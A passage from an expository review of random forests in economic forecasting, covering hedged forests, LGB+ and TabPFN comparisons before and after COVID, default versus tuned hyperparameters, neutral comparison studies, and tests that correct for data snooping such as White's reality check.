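The hedged forest's mean RMSE over the 12 horizons was 3.2 to 8.2 percent lower than the standard forest's. The gains were largest for core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and after recessions. Weighting all months equally removed most of the advantage and in three cases reversed it, so the gain comes mainly from favoring trees that fit the recent past.

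Hedging may partly be an indirect way of updating the forest, though Beck and Wolf do not test this. A tree closely fits the months in its own bootstrap sample, so trees that drew the latest months will tend to have small errors on them and receive larger weights. The hedged forecast would then give more weight to recent outcomes, much as a shorter training window would, while still using the older data to grow the trees.

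They did not tune either forest. The new method has its own settings, including the 15 percent decay, but it also beat the standard forest when they varied the decay between 2 and 30 percent. The main comparison involves only forests, so it doesn't show whether the hedged version beats an autoregression or ridge regression. A 5 percent improvement is larger than the forest's lead over ridge regression in the earlier inflation study, which suggests that reweighting the same trees can matter as much as choosing between a forest and a good linear method.

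### Before and after the pandemic

The widest recent comparison is in *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026), which introduces a rival to the forest. Goulet Coulombe observes that trees waste data on persistence, which a few linear terms can capture. LGB+ is a form of boosting that can use both trees and linear terms. At each step, it fits a shallow tree to the current errors and, separately, a linear regression on the single predictor most correlated with them. It compares the two on observations left out of that step's sample and adds a small fraction of the better one to the forecast.

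Goulet Coulombe forecast six quarterly US series from FRED-QD one, two and four quarters ahead. The first test period runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The second starts in 2022 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production and in 2021 for the other three series, and ends in the first quarter of 2025. Goulet Coulombe used fixed settings for the forest (500 trees, 75 percent of the observations for each tree, a node size of 5 and random subsets of predictors) but tuned ridge regression and ordinary boosting by cross-validation.

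The other notable competitor is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial datasets. It takes the whole training sample and the new case as input and returns a prediction in one pass, without any fitting to the economic data. Because its training data are artificial, it cannot have memorized US economic history, which is a concern with models trained on internet text. The table gives the RMSE one quarter ahead relative to an autoregression with four lags, before and after COVID. The professional forecasts are the medians from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey.

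| Outcome | Forest | LGB+ | TabPFN | Professional forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 0.86 / 1.43 | 0.67 / 1.39 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 1.07 / 1.15 |
| GDP growth | 0.93 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 1.07 | 0.90 / 1.02 | 0.90 / 1.20 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.01 / 0.97 | 1.12 / 1.37 | 1.21 / 0.89 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.03 / 1.11 | 1.02 / 0.84 |
| Inflation | 0.96 / 1.18 | 0.90 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.16 | 0.86 / 1.59 |
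| Change in interest-rate spread | 0.96 / 0.98 | 1.06 / 0.80 | 1.05 / 0.82 | – |

The models' performance changed most sharply for unemployment. Before COVID, the forest cut the autoregression's error by 14 percent. LGB+ cut it by 33 percent, mostly because its linear part used past unemployment and new claims for unemployment benefits. After COVID, both did far worse than the autoregression. Of the three models, only TabPFN did as well after COVID as before.

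Across all six series and three horizons, the forest did better than the unemployment row suggests. Before COVID, it beat the autoregression in 12 of the 18 cases, LGB+ in 11 and TabPFN in ten, although its wins over LGB+ were mostly narrower than its losses on unemployment. After COVID, it beat the autoregression in only five cases and lost to LGB+ and TabPFN in 13 each.

The forest had the lowest error of the eight methods in two cases: the interest-rate spread one quarter ahead before COVID, and housing starts two quarters ahead afterward. It tied for the lowest in two more, GDP growth two quarters ahead and the spread four quarters ahead, both before COVID. It also did well in some of Goulet Coulombe's simulations. With 250 observations and an outcome that was a wavy function of the sum of four predictors, its R-squared was 29 percent in the least noisy data, against 21 percent for LGB+.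 In a noisy linear design of the same size, least squares reached 32 percent, LGB+ 27 percent and the forest 25 percent.

After COVID, the statistical methods forecast poorly largely because they predicted a recession from the interest-rate increases of 2022. LGB+, for example, relied on production of nondurable materials, which had usually fallen before earlier recessions. No recession came, and Goulet Coulombe notes that only the professional forecasters avoided predicting one. The professionals' error for unemployment four quarters ahead was 0.49 times the autoregression's, while the forest's was 1.45 times. For inflation one quarter ahead, however, the professionals' error was 59 percent larger than the autoregression's.

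Goulet Coulombe warns that the autoregression itself deteriorated after COVID, so the ratios for unemployment and industrial production are better for ranking methods than for judging their accuracy. A weak benchmark cannot explain the forest's poor figures, because it lowers every method's ratio, as it did in the macroforecast rerun. It may explain why every method beat the autoregression for GDP growth four quarters ahead, with ratios from 0.53 to 0.88. Unemployment may have the opposite problem, because the US rate moved little from 2022 to 2025. The autoregression's errors may therefore have been quite small in percentage points, and a modest extra error could then produce a high ratio.

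The second period is also very short, with 13 quarters for unemployment and 17 for inflation. One mistake about a recession affects several consecutive forecasts, so TabPFN's lead over the forest is based on roughly one episode. That lead still makes a pretrained model a serious competitor, particularly because it requires no tuning.

### Stock returns

Forests are also popular in finance, where the signal is much weaker. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu used more than 900 predictors to forecast the returns of individual US stocks. Medeiros and colleagues cite the study's finding that forests improve the forecasts substantially by allowing for nonlinear relations. In the version published in 2020, the forest's monthly out-of-sample R-squared was about 0.33 percent, compared with 0.40 percent for the best neural network. Gu, Kelly and Xiu tuned every method, including the forest, on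 validation data from before the test period.

An R-squared of 0.33 percent corresponds to a relative RMSE of about 0.998 against a forecast of zero. A macroeconomist would call that no improvement, but an investor can spread a tiny advantage over thousands of stocks. Success in predicting stock returns is therefore little guide to forecasting GDP or inflation, where there is one series and a few hundred observations.

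### Inflation forecasts at the European Central Bank

Central banks often want a forecast of the full distribution of inflation as well as a single number, and a forest can produce one with little extra computation. In *Density Forecasts of Inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes do this for the euro area with a quantile regression forest. The method uses the same weights on past outcomes as an ordinary forest but computes percentiles instead of an average. In the three-tree example, the weights on quarters with growth of 2 percent add up to 0.69 and those on quarters with growth of 3 percent to 0.31. The median forecast is 2 percent and the 90th percentile is 3 percent, while the ordinary forest predicts 2.31 percent.

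"Density Forecasts of Inflation: A Quantile Regression Forest Approach" applies the method to headline and core inflation in the euro area, with a large set of predictors. Its forecasts were roughly as accurate as those of the best linear models and surveys of forecasters. The median forecasts also moved closely with the ECB's own published forecasts and departed from a linear model in similar ways. The ECB's models are overwhelmingly linear, so its staff may be adding the nonlinearity when they adjust the models' output by judgment.

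A forest that agrees with the ECB's official forecast adds little to the point forecast, but it gives the ECB a check that doesn't depend on the same models or people.

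## The case for and against default settings as a neutral benchmark

Several of the forests in these forecasting comparisons were not tuned to the data. In the LGB+ comparison, for example, Goulet Coulombe tuned ridge regression and ordinary boosting but not the forest. Whether an untuned forest is a fair benchmark depends on why it was left untuned and how much the other methods were tuned.

### Why researchers leave the forest untuned

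A default value exists before the study begins, so the researcher cannot have picked it because it suited the test data. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, similarly recommend that hyperparameters in a comparison follow "standard practice rules".

Defaults also give researchers fewer ways to influence the result. A researcher who tunes must choose which settings to search, which values to try, how to validate them and which accuracy measure to use. With three reasonable options for each choice, there are 81 ways to tune the forest, all of them defensible. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, warn against exploiting uncertainty about the best tuning strategy, consciously or not, for "fishing for significance".

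They also make a practical case for defaults. In their experience as statistical consultants, applied researchers run methods in their simplest form because they lack time or expertise, or because journals favor simple analyses. Tuning can also be slow. In the benchmark by Probst and colleagues, the most accurate tuner took over 200 times as long as the default forest.

Default forests are also easier to reproduce. Couronné and colleagues ask anyone who tunes a forest to report every technical detail, but a reader can rerun a default forest from the package's name and version, which in their study was randomForest 4.6-12. The random draws will differ, but this matters little in a large forest. Premik re-estimated a model of women's labor supply with 20 random seeds in *Estimating the effects of universal transfers*, and the estimates barely changed in forests of 500 trees or more.

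The remaining argument is that forests perform almost as well without tuning. Beck and Wolf gave this reason for not tuning theirs, based on the stable results Medeiros and co-authors reported. But Beck and Wolf still replaced ranger's default mtry, so their argument supports the conventional settings for regression, not whatever default a package supplies.

Default settings are a neutral benchmark only if the loss from not tuning is small relative to the differences under study. In one example, Couronné and colleagues predict which of 876 sites in plant RNA the cell edits. The default forest had an accuracy of 0.729, against 0.722 for logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. When they varied mtry, node size and sample size one at a time, the forest's accuracy stayed between 0.713 and 0.729. They call this remarkably robust, and for most purposes it is, but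 the range is more than twice the forest's lead, so some of these settings would have put logistic regression ahead. The same concern applies to the inflation forecasts of Medeiros and colleagues, in which the forest's average RMSE was only 3 percent below that of ridge regression.

### Neutral comparison studies

Boulesteix and colleagues proposed their rule after surveying how researchers compare methods. They screened about 5,100 articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. Of these, 55 compared two or more classification methods on real data. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner.

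This is partly because researchers take more care with their own method. If a programming error makes a rival perform badly, they may accept the result, but they would look for the bug if their own method did as badly. They may also unintentionally choose poor hyperparameters for a rival. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* concludes that published results are probably considerably biased toward new methods.

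Boulesteix and colleagues define a comparison as neutral if the article's main purpose is the comparison itself, the researchers have no particular stake in any of the methods, and they choose the methods, data and accuracy measures rationally. The inflation study by Beck and Wolf and the LGB+ study fail the first condition, since each promotes a new method. The replication by Naghi and colleagues comes much closer to being neutral.

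Boulesteix and colleagues caution against using a paper about a new method to rank older ones, because the older methods probably received too little attention. Papers that compare a new method with a random forest may therefore understate the forest's accuracy.

Couronné and colleagues designed their study to be neutral. They compared only two methods, which they knew equally well, and ran the forest with its defaults: 500 trees, an mtry of √p and a node size of 1. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times on each of 243 datasets.

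| Measure | Logistic regression | Default forest | Share of datasets on which the forest did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.826 | 0.854 | 69.0% |
| AUC | 0.826 | 0.867 | 72.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.102 | 71.5% |

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Accuracy rose by 0.029 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 to 0.038, but the gain varied widely across datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.067.

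A comparison on a handful of datasets could easily have missed this gap. The number of datasets that a study needs to detect an average difference δ, with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent level, is roughly

$$M\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference across datasets. With σ = 0.067 and δ = 0.029, M is about 42. The median study in the survey by Boulesteix and colleagues used five datasets. Macroeconomists are worse off, since they usually have five or ten series from a single panel, and those series share the same recessions.

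### Which datasets to admit

Couronné and colleagues selected the 243 datasets from about 20,000 in OpenML, a public database. They kept the yes-or-no prediction problems and dropped datasets with missing values, obviously simulated data, duplicates, loading errors or more predictors than observations, which left 273. They then removed eight that failed or took too long to run, and another 22 because at least one method could not handle categorical predictors with many or previously unseen categories.

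These rules affect the result. The forest's advantage grew with the number of predictors, and it did comparatively badly on datasets with fewer than five. The two methods were about equally accurate when there were more than 100 observations per predictor, and the forest was much more accurate when there were fewer than ten.

An earlier version of the study, a technical report with the same title by Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2017), used 260 datasets and slightly different admission rules, including an explicit limit on dataset size. The forest again performed better on 69 percent of the datasets, with an average gain in accuracy of 0.032. But the correlation between its advantage and the ratio of predictors to observations was 0.10 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.25 and highly significant in the published version. The main finding held under both sets of rules, while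 one of the explanations for it appeared only under the later ones.

The report also records that logistic regression failed on all 18 of the datasets dropped for failures, while the forest failed on only three. Excluding these datasets therefore left a real weakness of logistic regression out of the comparison.

*Don't dismiss logistic regression* reports a similar comparison on 556 OpenML datasets, in which the forest's average lead in AUC was 0.061. The lead was 0.077 on the 277 among them of moderate size, with 5 to 110 predictors and 50 to 2,500 observations.

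These results may not carry over to macroeconomic forecasting. Beck and Wolf's inflation data have more predictors than training months, so the rule against having more predictors than observations would have excluded them. Couronné and colleagues studied only classification, and they present their findings as conditional on the datasets they included.

### What a default leaves open

Default settings come from earlier tuning. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that a value becomes standard because it gave better results than others, usually in unpublished comparisons. The default values for forests come from general-purpose test data, and Segal noted that nearly all the standard datasets of the time were hard to overfit. A default is neutral toward new data because it was tuned elsewhere, but that doesn't make it a good value. If economic panels need different settings, the default puts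 the forest at a disadvantage in every comparison, even when the researcher is honest.

The default mtry also differs between packages, so choosing a package means choosing a setting. The grf package, which many economists use to estimate causal effects, has a fourth rule, different from those in ranger, randomForest and scikit-learn. Its default is √p + 20, up to a maximum of p. With Beck and Wolf's 464 predictors, that would be 42, about twice ranger's default. A researcher who wanted a weak forest could choose a package whose defaults produced one and truthfully report using default settings.

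Premik varied mtry from 5 to 300 in grf, with 379 predictors, and only the lowest value moved any of the estimates outside the original 95 percent confidence interval. That is reassuring for estimating the effects of a policy. It is weaker evidence for forecasting, where differences of 2 or 3 percent in RMSE decide the ranking and staying within a confidence interval would be a very loose standard.

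The most serious objection to default settings is that they favor the new method when the researcher has tuned it but not the forest. Suppose a forest has an RMSE of 1.00 with its defaults and 0.98 after tuning, while the new method has an RMSE of 1.01 before tuning and 0.97 after. Comparing the tuned method with the default forest gives a gain of 3 percent. If both are tuned, the gain is 1 percent, and if neither is, the new method is 1 percent worse. Part of the reported 3 percent gain therefore comes from tuning only one of the two methods.

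### Why one rule for every method is not equal treatment

Methods differ in how much they need tuning, so running them all with their defaults may not be a fair comparison. Gradient boosting, the forest's closest relative, needs a lot of tuning. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing its settings on 59 datasets, 36 with numerical outcomes and 23 with categories. Each approach could try 135 combinations of settings, except the defaults and one method that allocates its budget differently. The table shows how far each approach fell short, on average, of the best approach on each dataset. Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities.

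| How the settings were chosen | RMSE above the best | Log loss above the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package defaults | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Full search of a small fixed grid | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Hyperband, which drops weak candidates early | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Random choice from a large grid | 1.3% | 3.7% |
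| SMAC | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Parzen estimator, Bayesian optimization and SMAC all use the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. SMAC, which performed best, does this with a random forest that predicts the error from the settings.

Koster and Sigrist advise against relying on defaults. They found that searches of fewer than about 100 trials gave worse results with every method, and they warn that searches this small can materially distort conclusions about both models and tuning methods. They found no small group of settings that matter most, whereas most of a forest's gain from tuning usually comes from mtry.

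The study did not include forests, so it does not directly compare the two methods. A rough comparison is possible for classification. Boosting was about 3 percent less accurate with default settings than with the best tuning. In a supplementary analysis by Couronné and colleagues on other datasets, tuning a forest raised its accuracy by about 0.01, or a little over 1 percent.

Using defaults instead of tuned settings can change which method ranks first. Suppose tuned boosting has an RMSE of 0.95 and a forest has 1.00 with or without tuning. If boosting loses as much from its defaults as it did on average in the table, its RMSE rises to about 1.09. The forest would then rank first by a wide margin when both methods use defaults, but second when both are tuned. Giving each method 20 tuning trials would not be neutral either, because that is nearly enough to search a forest's mtry thoroughly,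 while boosting in this study had up to nine settings to search.

### Forests as a yardstick for economic theory

Economists also use flexible algorithms to judge how much of the predictable behavior in a dataset a theory explains. If a random forest used this way predicts poorly, the theory looks better than it is.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as

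$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

E_naive is the expected error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. E_theory is the error of the theory with its best parameter values, and E_best is the lowest error any prediction from the same variables could achieve. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses the same ratio.

In one of their applications, people try to imitate the flips of a fair coin, and the task is to predict the eighth flip a person writes down from the first seven. Always predicting a 50 percent chance of heads gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The better of two theories, which assumes that people switch between heads and tails too often, gives 0.2492. That is a reduction of 0.3 percent, but perfect prediction is impossible here. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error by averaging the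 eighth flip separately for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven, using about 21,000 strings, or some 164 per sequence. This method, called table lookup, had an error of 0.2441. The theory therefore achieves 0.0008 of a possible 0.0059 reduction in error, which makes it 14 percent complete.

Table lookup needs many observations with identical predictors, and most economic data have few or none. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to treat the error of a flexible algorithm as a proxy for the best achievable error. If the algorithm is a forest, replacing E_best with E_forest gives

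$$\text{measured completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{forest}}}=\frac{\text{completeness of the theory}}{\text{completeness of the forest}}$$

When a theory's score is its improvement over a naive rule divided by the forest's improvement, a forest that captures only 80 percent of the achievable improvement inflates every theory's score by a quarter. For example, if the naive rule has an error of 100, the theory 70 and the best possible prediction 50, the theory's score should be 60 percent. The forest's error would be 60, which raises the score to 75 percent.

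| Error of the forest | Measured completeness of the theory |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 60% |
| 55 | 67% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 70 | 100% |

In the last row, a forest with poor settings makes an incomplete theory look complete, and an economist might stop looking for a better one. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a particular algorithm is only a lower bound on the achievable accuracy, and that nobody knows in advance how far apart the two are.

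Bagged trees served only as a check on the table lookup. They came very close to it on the coin flips (0.2442) and on the values that people assign to lotteries (65.65 against 65.58). On one set of strategic games their error was higher, at 0.45 against 0.41, so using them as the benchmark would have made theories of play in those games seem more complete.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, gave the forest a larger role. Their data cover 44 groups of experimental subjects, who stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. The predictors are the two prizes and the probability of the larger one. The paper used the forest's default settings, which don't limit tree depth, so trees kept splitting until all observations in each final group had the same outcome or only one observation remained.

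A random forest trained and tested within the same group of subjects predicted better than both expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, had an average error 1.06 times the forest's. Expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the forest's. If better tuning cut the forest's error by 3 percent, the ratio for cumulative prospect theory would rise to about 1.09, and its gap with the forest would grow by about half.

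Tuning tree depth is unlikely to bring such a large improvement here, because repeated observations limit how much the default forest can overfit. Many subjects valued the same lottery, and a tree cannot separate observations with identical predictors. Even the deepest possible tree therefore predicts the average answer for each lottery in its bootstrap sample, much as a lookup table would. This probably also explains why bagging did so well on the lotteries in the earlier study. Data on wages or house prices contain few exact repeats, so economists have less reason to trust a default forest as a benchmark there.

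The ranking changed when Andrews and colleagues trained on one group of subjects and predicted another. They divided each error by an estimate of the best achievable error in the new group. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. The forest did worse mainly when the groups had faced different lotteries, and the methods did about equally well when the lotteries were the same.

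They also tried choosing the hyperparameters by cross-validation within the training group, and the black-box methods then transferred worse than with default values. This is the best evidence for defaults. The same could happen in forecasting, because tuning finds the settings that suit the validation data, and those settings may be too specific to the past if the economy changes afterward. A single application with three predictors cannot show how often this happens.

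### Three compromises

Researchers can report the forest twice, once with default settings and once tuned. Couronné and colleagues did this for 67 of their datasets, from biology and medicine. Tuning gave a small gain on average and helped most where the default forest had done badly against logistic regression. Readers can therefore use the tuned result to see when the defaults are responsible for a poor score. However, someone promoting a new method can put the comparison with the weaker forest in the abstract and the other in an appendix.

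Another option is to give every method the same tuning budget, as Koster and Sigrist did. The budget has to be large enough for the method that needs the most tuning, so a replay of history takes a lot of computation. Over the 456 test months that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used, refitting a forest every month takes 456 fits for each series and horizon. Retuning it every two years, with 135 trials and five-fold cross-validation, would add 19 × 135 × 5 = 12,825 fits, about 28 times as many.

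"The same budget" is also ambiguous, because a trial of one method can take far longer than a trial of another. Koster and Sigrist had to match Hyperband to the other methods by the number of boosting steps, since it doesn't run full trials. An autoregression with 12 candidate lag lengths can use only 12 trials of a 135-trial budget. An equal budget is best understood as a common upper limit, which some methods will not reach.

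The compromise that needs the least computation is to fix a small grid in advance and tune only within it. This worked badly for boosting, even with a grid of 135 combinations, as the second row of the table on boosting shows. It suits forests better because one setting accounts for most of the gain from tuning. A grid of four values for mtry (√p, p/3, 2p/3 and p) spans the range of the package defaults and would add only 19 × 4 × 5 = 380 fits in the same exercise, fewer than the monthly refitting requires. Three of the four values are defaults in widely used software, so a reader has little reason to suspect that the researcher picked them to suit the test data. The other settings could stay at their defaults, although very noisy outcomes such as stock returns would justify adding a larger node size to the grid.

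## How ex post tuning distorts forecast comparisons

Ex post tuning happens when a researcher who is disappointed by the test errors changes the forest's settings, the test period or the accuracy measure, runs the exercise again and reports the better result. This makes a method look more accurate than it is, even if every choice is defensible and nobody means to mislead. Fixing a small grid of settings in advance prevents the researcher from using the test errors to choose them.

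### The best of fifty equally accurate forests

Suppose a researcher fits 50 versions of a forest, each exactly as accurate as the benchmark, with a true relative RMSE of 1. In a finite test period, each version's measured relative RMSE differs from 1 by chance, say with a standard error of 0.03. This figure is realistic, since the p-values for the two forests in the macroforecast rerun imply standard errors of roughly 0.017 and 0.022 with 455 test months, and these would rise to 0.03 if the test period were shortened to about 150 to 240 months.

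If the 50 chance errors are independent, the lowest is on average 2.25 standard errors below zero. The forest that looks best then has a measured relative RMSE of about 0.933 and appears 6.7 percent more accurate than it is.

Independence is too pessimistic, because versions of a forest tend to do well or badly together. If any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the measured relative RMSE of version i is

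$$r_i = 1 + 0.03\,\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\big)$$

where Z_0 is luck that all versions share, Z_i is luck specific to version i, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. Choosing the lowest r_i exploits only the specific part, so the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 0.316 and the best of the 50 forests appears 2.1 percent better than it is.

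| Versions tried | Apparent gain, ρ = 0 | Apparent gain, ρ = 0.5 | Apparent gain, ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 6.9% | 3.1% |

Even 2.1 percent matters in this field, because the forest's average lead over ridge regression in the inflation study by Medeiros and colleagues was 3 percent. Nothing suggests that they selected their forest in this way. Ex post selection also makes significance tests misleading. The best of 50 forests that are no more accurate than the benchmark passes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level 92 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and about 17 percent if their correlation is 0.9.

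Forests with different settings are highly correlated because they make similar forecasts. If b is the benchmark's forecast and f is the forest's, the forest's gain in a given month is

$$(y-b)^2-(y-f)^2=(f-b)(2y-f-b)$$

Two forests with mtry values of 42 and 60 learn from the same data and each average hundreds of trees, so their forecasts f are nearly the same, and so are their gains. When one correctly forecasts a jump in unemployment, the other probably does too.

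Other choices change the forecasts much more, or change which months are used to evaluate them. A researcher who tries every combination of three sets of predictors, three training windows, two transformations of the target, two test periods and four values of mtry has 144 versions. If the average correlation between versions is about 0.5, the best will appear roughly 5.6 percent better than it is. The number of versions matters less than how different they are, since 50 versions with a correlation of 0.5 produce more bias than 1,000 with a correlation of 0.9.

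In practice, versions also differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. If true relative RMSEs have standard deviation τ and the luck specific to each version has standard deviation s, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average version is τ²/(τ² + s²). With 50 versions, a correlation of 0.9 and τ = 0.005, the winner leads by about 2.4 percent, of which only 0.5 percentage points are genuine.

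Selection can also make the forest look worse when it is the benchmark. A researcher who reports the best of 50 versions of a new method and the worst of 50 forests creates a gap of about 4.3 percent between equally accurate methods, assuming a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Using package defaults for the forest prevents selection among forests, but it does not limit the search over versions of the new method.

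### Choosing the test period, the window and the measure

The simplest form of ex post tuning is choosing settings by their test errors. Readers can rarely detect it, because an article that reports an mtry of 60 looks the same whether the researcher chose that value before or after seeing the errors. Tuning on months before each forecast origin prevents this form of ex post tuning but not several others.

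Researchers can tune the start date of the test period after seeing the results. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, compared a benchmark regression with a larger one that adds useless predictors, re-estimating both on an expanding window. They let the researcher start the test period anywhere between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the sample and report the start date with the lowest p-value. A test at the 5 percent level then rejects the benchmark 15 percent of the time with one useless predictor and nearly 22 percent with five.

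Searching over late start dates for the test period distorts the results most. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent of the way through the sample is enough to push the rejection rate above 10 percent, probably because short test periods overlap less. The last 10 percent of the sample is half of the last 20 percent, whereas the last 80 percent is eight-ninths of the last 90 percent, so late dates give the researcher more nearly separate chances to reject. Real predictability, by contrast, is easiest to detect with an early start date, which makes the test period long.

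Hansen and Timmermann also forecast monthly US stock returns from the default spread, the gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Their data ran from 1926 to 2010. As they moved the start of the test period from July 1934 to May 2002, the test statistic ranged from −6.77 (unfavorable to the default spread) to 2.01 (favorable). They propose a test that allows for a search over start dates. With one extra predictor, the lowest p-value over all start dates must be below 1.3 percent for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

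Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the length of a rolling training window. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) list exchange-rate studies that used monthly windows of 93, 120 and 216 months and quarterly windows of 42 to 104 quarters. They compute a test such as Diebold and Mariano's for every window length between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, then compare the largest or the average value with a critical value specific to that statistic. Testing many windows can also uncover predictability that a single arbitrary window misses, and their evidence for exchange-rate models became stronger when they did so.

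Neither solution transfers easily to forests. Hansen and Timmermann's critical values are for comparing two linear regressions, one of which contains the other. Rossi and Inoue allow other comparisons, but their examples use models with a fixed set of parameters. Both solutions would also take a lot of computing. With 700 months of data, there are 491 window lengths between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, and a forest refitted every month would need about 172,000 fits for each series and horizon. Reporting results for four or five window lengths would be more practical.

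A researcher can also choose the accuracy measure after seeing the results. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates demand for a product that sells in only 30 percent of months, with an average of five units in those months. Mean demand is 1.5 units a month, but the median is zero. Always predicting zero gives a mean absolute error of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for always predicting the mean. The mean forecast has the lower RMSE, at about 2.54 compared with 2.95 for the zero forecast.

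In one experiment, a neural network that forecasts the median beat the general-purpose statistical methods by 22 to 26 percent on scaled absolute error but did worse than them on scaled squared error. Forecasting zero every month gave an even lower scaled absolute error than the network. Inflation and output are less extreme, but a few large forecast errors in a recession can also reverse a ranking when the measure changes from absolute to squared error.

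Finally, the designer of a study knows how history turned out. In a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, the algorithm forecasts 2007 without data from the 2008 crisis, but the person who chose the predictors knows that credit spreads and housing mattered. They may also have built the method because existing ones missed that recession. No statistical correction fully removes this advantage, since there is only one history to test on and other researchers have already searched it for methods that work.

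### Tests that allow for many methods

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, provides a way to test whether the best of many methods beats a benchmark. "Data snooping" is the term for using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions from it. With l methods and n test months, the test takes five steps:

1. For each method k and month t, subtract the method's squared error from the benchmark's to get d_{k,t}, which is positive when the method does better.
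2. Average these differences over the months and compute V, the largest value of √n d̄_k across the l methods.
3. Build an artificial test period of n months by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random, with random lengths, and use the same months for every method.
4. Compute the same statistic for the artificial period after subtracting each method's actual average: V* is the largest value of √n (d̄*_k − d̄_k).
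5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of the V* values that are at least as large as V.

The null hypothesis is that no method beats the benchmark. The subtraction in step 4 simulates the case where every method is exactly as good as the benchmark, so V* measures how good the best one looks by luck alone. Because step 3 draws the same months for all methods, the test accounts for the correlation between the methods.

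In the example of the 50 forests, a single forest chosen in advance needs a measured relative RMSE below about 0.951 to beat the benchmark at the 5 percent level. The best of 50 needs one below about 0.931 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and below about 0.908 if they are independent.

The test resamples errors the researcher already has, so it requires no refitting. White's proof covers models whose estimated parameters converge as the sample grows, and a forest has no such parameters. A researcher can still apply the test by taking the forecasts as given, as Diebold and Mariano did when they introduced their own test.

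Bad methods make good ones harder to detect in the reality check. Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, attributes this to the test treating every method as if it were as good as the benchmark, however badly it did, and not standardizing the average differences. Suppose a forest beats the benchmark by 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only method tested. The researcher also tried a very poor method whose loss differences are three times as variable. Step 4 sets that method's average difference to zero, and its large swings dominate V*. The 5 percent critical value rises from about 1.6 of the forest's standard errors to about 4.9, so the forest's result is no longer significant.

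Hansen's test of superior predictive ability corrects both features. It divides each method's average by its own standard error, and it no longer treats a method as a serious rival if its record is clearly worse than the benchmark's. In the version published in 2005, the cutoff for "clearly worse" is √(2 log log n) standard errors, or about 1.9 for n = 300 months. The test requires the same forecast errors as the reality check, plus an estimate of each standard error that allows for autocorrelation.

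The model confidence set needs no benchmark. It starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst method and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the surviving set contains the best method at least 95 percent of the time when the tests use the 5 percent level. With noisy data and a short test period, the set may contain nearly every method. In that case, the data do not establish the ranking, even if a study's table has the forest 2 percent ahead.

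All three procedures require the errors of every method the researcher tried, including the discarded ones. Suppose a researcher tries 50 independent versions and submits only the best five to White's test. The critical value for five methods is about 2.3 standard errors, and the best of 50 exceeds it 40 percent of the time. If the researcher submits only the winner, the test reduces to an ordinary comparison of two methods, with the 92 percent false-positive rate from the earlier example.

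White adds that allowing for other researchers' searches would also require their forecast errors. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) approached this by testing simple stock-trading rules against the full set of rules from which they came. This is harder for forests because nobody has a list of all the versions economists have run on the same US data.

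### Forecasts of civil war

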